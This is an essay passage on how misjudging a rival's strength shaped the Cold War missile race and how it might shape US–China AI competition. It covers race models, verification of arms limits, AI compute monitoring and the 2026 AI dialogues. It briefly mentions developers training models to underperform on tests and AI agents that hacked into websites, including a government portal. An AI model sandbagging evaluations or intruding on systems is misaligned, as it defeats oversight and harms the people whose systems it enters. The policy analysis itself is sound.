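| Date of American plan | Minutemen planned | Latest majority forecast of Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961, Eisenhower's last budget | about 540 | 400 by mid-1963 |
| March 1961, Kennedy's first changes | about 600 | 400 by mid-1963 |
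| Early 1962 | about 800 | 75–125 by mid-1963 |
| Late 1964 | 1,000 | "some hundreds" by 1967 |

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, yet he left office with plans for 540 missiles, more than half of the eventual force. Those plans followed three years of alarming estimates and pressure from Congress, so they don't show what he would have built without the alarm. But the Kennedy administration added about 400 Minutemen after September 1961, by which time US intelligence agencies had sharply cut their count of Soviet launchers. If belief in the gap had been driving the programme directly, the new count should have slowed it.

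Domestic politics explains the later increases better. Arthur Schlesinger, who was in the White House, wrote in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that some of Kennedy's staff thought the plan provided more missiles than the country needed. McNamara had already cut the Air Force's much larger request and was fighting the Air Force over a new bomber, and Schlesinger suspected that he did not want to fight over Minuteman too. In the journalist David Halberstam's blunter account, Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 missiles if 450 would do, and McNamara replied that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". Desmond Ball's detailed study of the decision, *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), also gives great weight to such bargaining.

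The false belief still mattered because it had helped create political pressure that outlasted it. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and, having promised to close it, he could not easily announce a smaller missile force than his predecessor's. The belief therefore probably added hundreds of missiles to a large force that the United States would have built anyway.

### Cuba and the Soviet build-up

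On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. Khrushchev now knew that his bluff had failed. In May 1962 he decided to send missiles to Cuba, with about 40 launchers. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers that summer, so the plan would have roughly doubled the number of launchers that could reach the United States. It would have done so with medium-range missiles, which the Soviets already had in quantity. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened the balance of power.

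He also wrote that he wanted to protect Cuba, and he had good reason to think it needed protection. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to bring down Fidel Castro's government. He was also angry about the American missiles in Turkey, which were within range of Soviet cities. Historians disagree about how much each of these motives mattered, and he may not have ranked them himself.

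Minuteman can't have been the main cause, since the first ten missiles became ready to fire only during the crisis, in October 1962. Khrushchev was reacting to the bombers, submarines and older missiles that the Americans already had, to their announced plans, and to the exposure of his own weakness by a correct American estimate. Correcting the overestimate may therefore have provoked Moscow more than the overestimate did.

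The American missile build-up plausibly helped to start the later Soviet expansion, but it is a weaker explanation for the expansion's size. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. In March 1963 the Soviet government approved the SS-11, which was light and cheap like Minuteman and became the most numerous Soviet ICBM. However, it had approved the heavy SS-9 in April 1962, before the crisis, and Penkovsky had reported a huge missile effort nearly a year before that. The Soviets also kept building long after the Americans had stopped at 1,054 launchers. Harold Brown, then secretary of defence, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets built whether the Americans were building or cutting.

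Rushing to deploy missiles can also make them less safe. John Rubel, then a Pentagon research official, later said that under the original Minuteman design, crews could fire a squadron's 50 missiles only as a group, and stray electrical pulses might have imitated the launch signal. It isn't clear that haste caused the fault, but fixing it took time and a great deal of money that the Air Force could have spent on more missiles. Several formal models describe this trade-off between safety and speed.

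### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety effort, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

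A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. When µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

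The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. One example has two teams (n = 2), with e = 1 and µ = 2.

With no information, neither team knows any capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it would have won half the time anyway and would now be less safe when it did. The gain equals the cost when

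s = µ / (en) = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1

Both teams take every precaution, and there is no disaster.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1) = x / 2

A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak one gambles.

With public information, each team knows both teams' capabilities. Only the leader's margin, Δ, matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, the leader chooses 0.2. Its score is then 1.4, which the other team could match only by dropping all its precautions.

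| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster, private information | Risk of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |

Public knowledge calms teams that are far apart and frightens teams that are close. The effect on the average depends on how often each happens. For private information, the average risk over all possible pairs is

(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) = 4/12 = 1/3

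and for public information it is

(µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ / (e(n + 1)) + 1 = 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12

The average risk rises from zero with no information to 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information.

The order changes when there is less enmity (e = 0.5) and skill matters less (µ = 1). The risk is then about 56 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams and the original values, it is at least 60 percent in all three conditions.

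The safest condition, in which no team knows its own capability or its rivals', is also the least realistic. "Racing to the Precipice" said in 2013 that this condition described AI research fairly well, since developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. It fits less well now that companies test each new model against its predecessors and its rivals.

### When luck can decide the race

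In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the structure but let luck play a part. If one state's score is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. They expect m to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

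In the simplest case, two states know they are equal, and each regards losing as no better than disaster. Each state's best safety level is then 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. At m = 4 each state takes half the possible precautions, and at m = 10 it takes a fifth. The table gives the risk of disaster under the model's payoffs for this case and for two unequal pairs.

| Decisiveness | Equal capability | Leader ahead by 0.5 | Leader ahead by 1 |
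|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| m = 4 | 50% | 39% | 15% |
| m = 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Equal states are the most dangerous pair in every row except the top one, where m = 2. In that row, equal states have no reason to cut corners, but a state that knows it is behind still takes some risk to catch up.

In the model, across all possible pairs of states, public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk compared with private information when decisiveness is low or moderate, because close rivals quickly become more careful when they know that luck may decide the race. Weak states that know only their own position change much less. Public knowledge raises the risk when decisiveness and enmity are both high, because close rivals then know that a small cut in safety could decide the result. In one simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public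 information was more dangerous than private information above m = 6.

The difference is sometimes small. At the same values, but if luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent in both conditions. If capability matters more (µ = 4, with e = 1), they give a risk of 8 percent with private information and 23 percent with public information. A government would need to know roughly how decisive the race was, and how much skill mattered in it, to tell whether publishing its capabilities would help.

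Emery-Xu and colleagues find signs of rising decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast progress much better. They spent far more, worked in secret and accepted more danger. This fits the model, but the United States' entry into the war in December 1941 would have had much the same effect.

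The paper also cites the space race as a case in which public knowledge of a close rival led to a riskier contest, and the failed Vanguard launch is consistent with that. But the Army launched the first American satellite on an existing rocket, so greater risk-taking explains only part of the quick response. Because the cases were chosen to illustrate the model, they can't show how often it would predict correctly.

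### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

In both models, someone outside the race decides what the players know, whereas real governments choose how much to reveal. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström study this choice in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a small power may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. A big power must decide whether to attack without knowing if the small power has them.

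Refusing inspections can protect a small power even if it has no weapons, because the big power cannot be sure that it is unarmed. The small power then has less reason to build weapons. Suppose the big power will attack only if it thinks the chance that its rival is armed is below 30 percent. If three in ten small powers are armed and none allows inspections, all ten are safe. If inspectors could see everything, the seven unarmed states would be exposed and would want weapons too. Secrecy can therefore reduce the spread of weapons, although the big power loses by not knowing which states are dangerous.

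Khrushchev's ambiguity resembled this, and it partly worked, since it made his threats over Berlin more frightening than four launchers justified. But the United States had another option besides attacking or holding back. It was rich enough to quickly build more missiles than it imagined the Soviets had, which made the bluff riskier.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows that a small doubt about a rival's intentions can start an arms race. In its model, each government has a small chance of being a type that always arms. Otherwise, it would rather not arm if its rival doesn't. Fear of the aggressive type leads some peaceful governments to arm. Others expect this and arm too, and under some conditions everyone ends up arming. If the aggressive type is rare enough, exchanging messages can almost eliminate the risk of a race, even though neither side can verify what the other says.

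### The AI-race papers of 2026

Recent papers on AI races disagree about whether uncertainty is dangerous, mainly because they mean different kinds of uncertainty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant work. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad losing control of the AI would be, and technological uncertainty, σ, which works much like luck in the previous model.

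In this model, σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is 0.1, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race will both race if each thinks a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. From 1.6 to 8.9 times, a pause by both is stable, but each would pause only if it trusted the other to do so. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Doubling σ favours restraint by lowering the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that doubts it can win by sprinting has less reason to try.

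In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry instead about uncertainty over the balance of power, and make their case without a formal model. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of it are imprecise, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Each might then enter a crisis expecting to win. A government might also attack first because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

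The two arguments are compatible. A state that doubts whether cutting corners will win a race may take more care in its laboratories, but its doubts about its rival could also make it more willing to fight. Which effect matters more depends on whether accidents or wars are the greater danger, and neither paper measures that. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons why a preventive attack is unlikely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They add that dismissing superintelligence could also lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of it.

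Two other papers differ on what kind of game the states are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take their title from a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. Misjudging a rival's intentions does much more harm in a trust dilemma, where it can be the only reason a state races, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where the state would race anyway.

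### The assumptions that matter most

Most of these models assume a single winner. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI races. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and the losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The evidence is the recollections of the people who ran the game, and the players were not heads of government, but the result is a reasonable challenge to the single-winner assumption.

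Dropping it has two opposite effects. If coming second is less bad, enmity falls. In the two-team example above, halving e lowers the risk with public information from 42 to 23 percent. But if the loser also finishes and uses its own system, either system could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states then take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit from its own care.

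The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone, so even the winner has a reason to hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. The missile race fits the models less well, because an extra Minuteman mostly cost the Americans money and alarmed the Soviets, neither of which is a shared accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races to invent a weapon from races to accumulate more of it, and the growth to 1,000 Minutemen was largely the second kind.

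The early models assume that no state considers losing worse than disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison between a future AI race and the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". An official who thinks that way would accept more risk than any state in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where enmity cannot exceed 1, the level at which losing is as bad as disaster. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues let catastrophe be worse than defeat, so they find more room for a pause.

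Treating each state as one rational player is a further simplification. It can be far from the truth, as in the Minuteman decision, when McNamara had to choose a number of missiles that would satisfy the Air Force and Congress as well as deter Moscow. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that parties, agencies and companies pursue their own aims inside each country.

### Wrong beliefs

A player in these models may be uncertain about its rival's capability, but it can't be badly mistaken, because it knows the true range of possibilities and how likely each one is. American analysts in 1960 did not know that range, since even the lowest forecast that August was more than twice the true figure. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of private information, but the Americans' problem was that they believed they were behind when they were ahead.

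Roussel and colleagues leave mistaken beliefs to future work, but their model can show what such a reversal does. Suppose one state leads by 0.2 in a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1, and both think catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. The leader's best choice is to pause even if the other side races. The laggard races and wins 38 percent of the time, and the total risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent. If the leader wrongly thinks it is 0.2 behind, it reasons like the laggard and races too. This mistaken belief alone raises the risk to 15 percent.

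Misjudging the size of the gap can do just as much harm. In the earlier two-team example, suppose a team with a capability of 1.6 faces a rival at 0.4 but believes the rival is at 1.4. It cuts its safety from 1 to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from zero to 80 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues briefly make the same general point, citing earlier work on how overestimating a rival leads to too much investment in capability.

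A still larger overestimate might make a state give up, as Khrushchev hoped. Whether the state gives up depends partly on how hostile it is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The United States in 1960 was hostile, capable and convinced it could close the gap, so exaggerating Soviet strength was unlikely to discourage it.

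Underestimating a rival, by contrast, can make disaster less likely, even though the leader loses the race. Suppose the rival is at 1.4, but the leader thinks it is at 0.4 and takes every precaution. A rival that knows the truth can keep its own safety at almost 0.8 and still win. The risk of disaster is then about 20 percent, compared with 80 percent if both had known how close they were.

That result depends on the race ending before the leader discovers its mistake. These models let each side choose only once, but real races continue after a surprise. Americans who had underestimated Soviet rocketry before Sputnik overestimated Soviet missile forces soon after. The sudden discovery that a rival is close moves both sides towards the most dangerous part of the table.

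A state's mistaken belief about a rival can also change what the rival does. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one state's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. McNamara described his missiles as insurance against a force that the Soviets might build. Soviet planners could see 1,000 Minutemen but not his reasons, so the American force could easily look to them like preparation for a first strike. If they built more missiles in response, the Soviet force moved closer to the American forecast, and analysts counting the new silos could not tell how many were a reaction to that mistaken forecast.

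## What misjudgement means for mutual restraint in AI

In mutual restraint, each rival limits what it builds on condition that the other does the same. Each must be able to check that the other is complying, but a closed rival withholds the information needed to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union was still secretive but satellites could photograph its launchers.

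### Open Skies

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev told him the same day that the proposal, which became known as Open Skies, was a scheme for spying. In May the Soviets had themselves proposed putting inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields to watch for preparations for a surprise attack.

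The Americans had little to lose from Open Skies, because outsiders could already learn a good deal about their forces from newspapers and budget hearings. The Soviets relied on secrecy to hide their bases and their weakness. Photographs of Soviet airfields would have corrected the US Air Force's overestimate of the Bison force, but they would also have shown American bomber crews where to strike and how little the Soviets had to retaliate with.

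Eisenhower soon got many of the photographs without permission. The U-2 made its first test flight two weeks after the Geneva proposal, and satellites such as Corona replaced it over the Soviet Union after 1960. In 1962 Soviet diplomats asked the United Nations to condemn gathering intelligence from space. They dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites.

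That year's test ban treaty covered only what a rival could detect from a distance. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where an explosion could look like an earthquake on distant seismographs. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases. The Soviets offered no more than three, and both countries went on testing underground.

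### The monitoring rules of 1972

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. Both texts contained the same rules on monitoring. Each side would use its own satellites and sensors, which the texts called "national technical means of verification", to check the other's compliance. Neither side would interfere with the other's monitoring, for example by blinding a satellite, or deliberately conceal what the other needed to see. Both could continue their existing building practices, so a shipyard with a roof could keep it.

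The Soviets did not have to admit inspectors or even supply numbers for their own weapons, so the negotiators worked mostly from American figures. In *Cold Dawn* (1973), the journalist John Newhouse describes a Soviet general asking an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians.

The two sides also created a commission where they could raise suspicions privately. In 1973 American analysts saw new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile bases and feared they would hold extra missiles. Soviet delegates replied that the silos were launch-control centres, and according to a 1978 State Department report, later observation supported this. The Soviets complained about large shelters over American silos being rebuilt, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

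### Why the agreements limited launchers

A silo was large, stayed in one place, took about a year and a half to build and had no civilian use, so photo interpreters could count silos with confidence. They could not see how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on multiple warheads (MIRVs), with inspectors to check it. The Soviets refused the inspectors and offered a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing. The Americans had no way to check production. They later put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, which raised the number of warheads from 550 to 1,650 without adding any launchers.

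Later negotiators worked around part of the problem. In a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never approved, they counted every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads seen in its flight tests. A 1991 treaty let inspectors look at the front ends of a few missiles each year.

Research was even harder to limit. The 1972 treaty prohibited developing space-based missile defences, but the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that the ban applied only once a country tested a prototype in the field. Neither side could observe what happened in the other's laboratories. In the same year, governments signed a convention that banned all biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme.

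### Enough transparency, but not too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but the same transparency can help a rival attack. Often, any monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating would also leave the monitored state too exposed. In one of their examples, Iraq's government had to let inspectors into sites connected with its own security after the 1991 Gulf War, while the United States was still threatening it.

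A simplified version of the argument uses four quantities. A state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses P if its rival catches it. The chance of detection is q. Honesty pays if

q > G / (G + P)

The state also suffers harm H from what monitoring reveals, and saves S because both sides build less. It will accept the agreement only if H is less than S. The table uses the invented values G = 3, P = 1 and S = 2, so q must exceed 75 percent.

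| What is monitored, and how | Chance of detection (q) | Harm from exposure (H) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos, by satellite | 95% | 0.1 | Agreement possible |
| Warheads, by satellite | 20% | 0.1 | Cheating pays |
| Warheads, by inspectors who may open any missile | 95% | 4 | State refuses inspection |

Satellites made H small because the Americans would have taken the photographs with or without a treaty. Soviet strength also reduced H. In 1955 a list of Soviet bomber bases might have let the Americans destroy most of the bombers on the ground. But by 1972 the Soviets had over 1,500 ICBM launchers as well as missile submarines, and could retaliate even if the Americans knew where every silo was.

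### What outsiders can see of AI

Governments might try to limit AI through the chips used to train it, data centres, model weights or training methods. A rival can observe some of these much more easily than others.

| What a limit might cover | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden | Cold War counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Which chips are inside, and who uses them for what | Silos |
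| Chips | Chip factories and some sales records | Where chips go after sale | Missiles in storage |
| Model weights | The weights if the developer releases them, or only the model's answers if it sells access | Unreleased models | Warheads under a nose cone |
| Training methods | Published papers | Unpublished work | Laboratory research |

Satellites can find the largest data centres but would miss some important training runs. A chip of the type DeepSeek used draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 therefore needed about 3 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary industrial buildings. A 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 such chips and, at V3's speed per chip, do nearly 60 times the computation of V3's training in 90 days. A limit on very large training runs is thus easier to check than a ban on all training.

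Even a well-monitored limit on computing power would weaken with time. SemiAnalysis cited one estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four each year. If so, after two years a developer under a fixed limit could achieve what once required 16 times as much computation. MIRVs weakened the launcher limits in a similar way.

Weights are the easiest of the four to hide or move. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. Engineers can remember training methods and take that knowledge elsewhere.

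Inspectors could learn more than satellites, but a map of data centres is also a list of targets for sabotage, and an inspector with access to the machines might steal the weights. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to reduce this exposure. Chips would occasionally store a compact record of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would later check a sample against the developer's account of its training. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of a country's chips, the chance that k randomly chosen chips would include at least one from that run is

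1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a run uses 1 percent of the chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip used in the run. But the sample must come from a complete list, and smuggled or secretly made chips would not be on it. Disputes over smuggling are therefore also disputes about whether anyone could verify a limit. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help monitor agreements, though each government would then have to trust that AI.

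Open weights are the closest thing AI has to satellite photographs, because they let Americans test many leading Chinese models without Beijing's permission, but Chinese testers have no such access to the best American models. An AI version of the 1972 rule against interference might let official testers on each side use the other's released models. A version of the rule against concealment might forbid training a model to detect tests and do worse on them.

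### How each error gets in the way

A government that overestimates its rival may think a pause would lock in its defeat. In early 1961 the United States had many more ICBM launchers than the Soviet Union, which had four. A freeze would have preserved that advantage, but Americans who believed in the missile gap would have seen it as accepting permanent inferiority. In AI, an official who thinks China is about to overtake the United States has the same reason to refuse a pause, whatever the true gap is.

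A government that underestimates its rival may see no need for the rival's consent. American officials who believe China cannot build advanced models without copying American ones may think that better security and chip controls will do more than any treaty. They will also see little reason to accept monitoring of their own companies in return for limits on a rival they expect to fail. In the model above, S will look to them too small to justify H.

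Beijing could make either mistake too. A Chinese government that judged American AI only by public releases might accept a freeze because it believed the two countries were almost level. If it then learned that American companies had much stronger unreleased models, it might conclude that Washington had deceived it and abandon the agreement.

### Whether a lead makes talks easier

In 2026 some American officials argued that confidence made restraint easier to discuss. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Washington could hold talks because it was ahead, and that the discussions would have been different if China had led by as much (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Similarly, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said in November that President Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions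 (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

This plausibly explains why talks began. A president who thinks he is winning is harder to accuse of surrender. But Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and Trump's statements show why confidence may not lead to one. In September he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year to 18 months or more, well above most measured gaps. He also suspected that calls for a slowdown were attempts to stop American progress.

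A new model release could also undermine a policy of talking from strength. Bessent told CNBC in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. If a new Chinese model convinced Washington that it had lost the lead, it would also lose its argument for talks, although accidents and misuse would be at least as dangerous as before.

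The Cold War gives the argument limited support. In January 1964, when the United States was far ahead, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic weapons. The Soviets refused the offer, which would have kept them behind and required inspections. Negotiations on limits began in 1969, as the Soviet missile force was catching up with the American one. Near-equality can make a race more dangerous, but it also means that the weaker side gives up less by accepting a freeze.

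The American lead in MIRVs made restraint look less urgent in 1970. The Soviets had their own MIRVs within about five years, and their larger missiles could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

### The US–China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their last talks on AI under President Joe Biden in May 2024. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers the two-year silence that followed remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to a new government dialogue in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that its purpose was to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state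 groups.

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported in early September that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump's return to office. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to regular exchanges about the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls these the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

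A channel between Washington and Beijing could help when one misjudges the other's intentions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A quick message might prevent retaliation, but the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe it.

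Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a narrow, voluntary channel that officials use routinely so that it works in an emergency. It would cover accidents, thefts and misuse by non-state groups, while governments would deal with clearly hostile acts by states outside it. That division is sensible once governments know the facts, but in the first hours of an intrusion neither may know whether it is a hostile act by a state. Officials should therefore be able to use the channel before they have identified the cause.

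The channel also works only if both governments answer it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the two countries' regular military talks on safety at sea as a model. They think those talks worked best when the meetings were routine and the subject narrow. China suspended the talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel could fail in the same way when the governments most needed it.

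### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November 2026, Bessent set out American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he did not commit the United States to slowing development. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

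Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. On AI, it reports only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, published shortly after the meeting, says the White House had not yet released its own account.

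American officials claimed more. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he speaks first of "any military decisions" and later of "no major military operation". The narrower version would let AI make many battlefield decisions without humans.

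Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that commitment considerably. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A satellite can't show whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or simply pressed a button. The promise may be sincere, but it gives neither side a way to detect cheating.

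Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them. At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because two governments can adopt guardrails without a global regulator. Still, the outcome at Shenzhen was a promise of further work, with no published limit on models, chips or training.

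### What shared testing would correct

The exchange of testing practice that Bessent proposed would mainly correct errors about what a score means. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates for V4, for example, differed by about six months, largely because they had chosen different tests. If each government knew how the other selected tasks, how many attempts a model got and whether its safeguards were on, they could at least tell why their estimates differed. Sharing these details would reveal little that helps a rival build a model. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* supports regular exchanges of this kind between technical experts, separate from disputes over chips, and would postpone limits on models until the two sides trust each other more.

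Joint evaluations would go further by having both sides test the same models under the same conditions. American and Soviet scientists did something similar with nuclear explosions in 1988. Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding a 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, based mostly on readings from distant seismic instruments. But seismic waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet site than from Nevada, so a Soviet explosion could seem larger than an American one of the same size. Each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site so they could check their seismic calculations directly. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

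An AI model differs from an explosion because its developer can make it seem weaker than it is. A high score on tasks the developer has never seen proves that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean only that the developer supplied an inferior model or trained the model to underperform. Joint tests are therefore better at correcting underestimates than overestimates. Evidence about chips and data centres would complement them, since it can suggest an upper limit on how much training a rival could have done.

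Private disclosure could correct errors about things outsiders can't test, such as unreleased models or planned training runs. But the rival may not believe it, because a government might exaggerate to intimidate, as Khrushchev did, or understate its progress to win a favourable limit. Private disclosure also doesn't change public opinion. Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that undermined claims of a bomber gap but could not show them to Congress. *International AI safety dialogues*, from the Washington research institute IAPS, recommends keeping individual speakers' remarks confidential but considering a published summary, so that each side knows the other shares its concerns.

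The main objection is that disclosure helps a rival catch up. Bessent has accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models through distillation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, so his department has reason to limit what it shares. The objection is strongest for training methods, which a competent rival can copy as soon as it understands them. It also applies, less strongly, to test results. Soviet physicists benefited from knowing that an atomic bomb would work, and a competitor can similarly learn from a high score that an approach is worth trying. But American companies already advertise such scores when they release a model, so sharing them with Beijing would reveal little. Results for an unreleased model would reveal more, but they could also correct the largest remaining errors.
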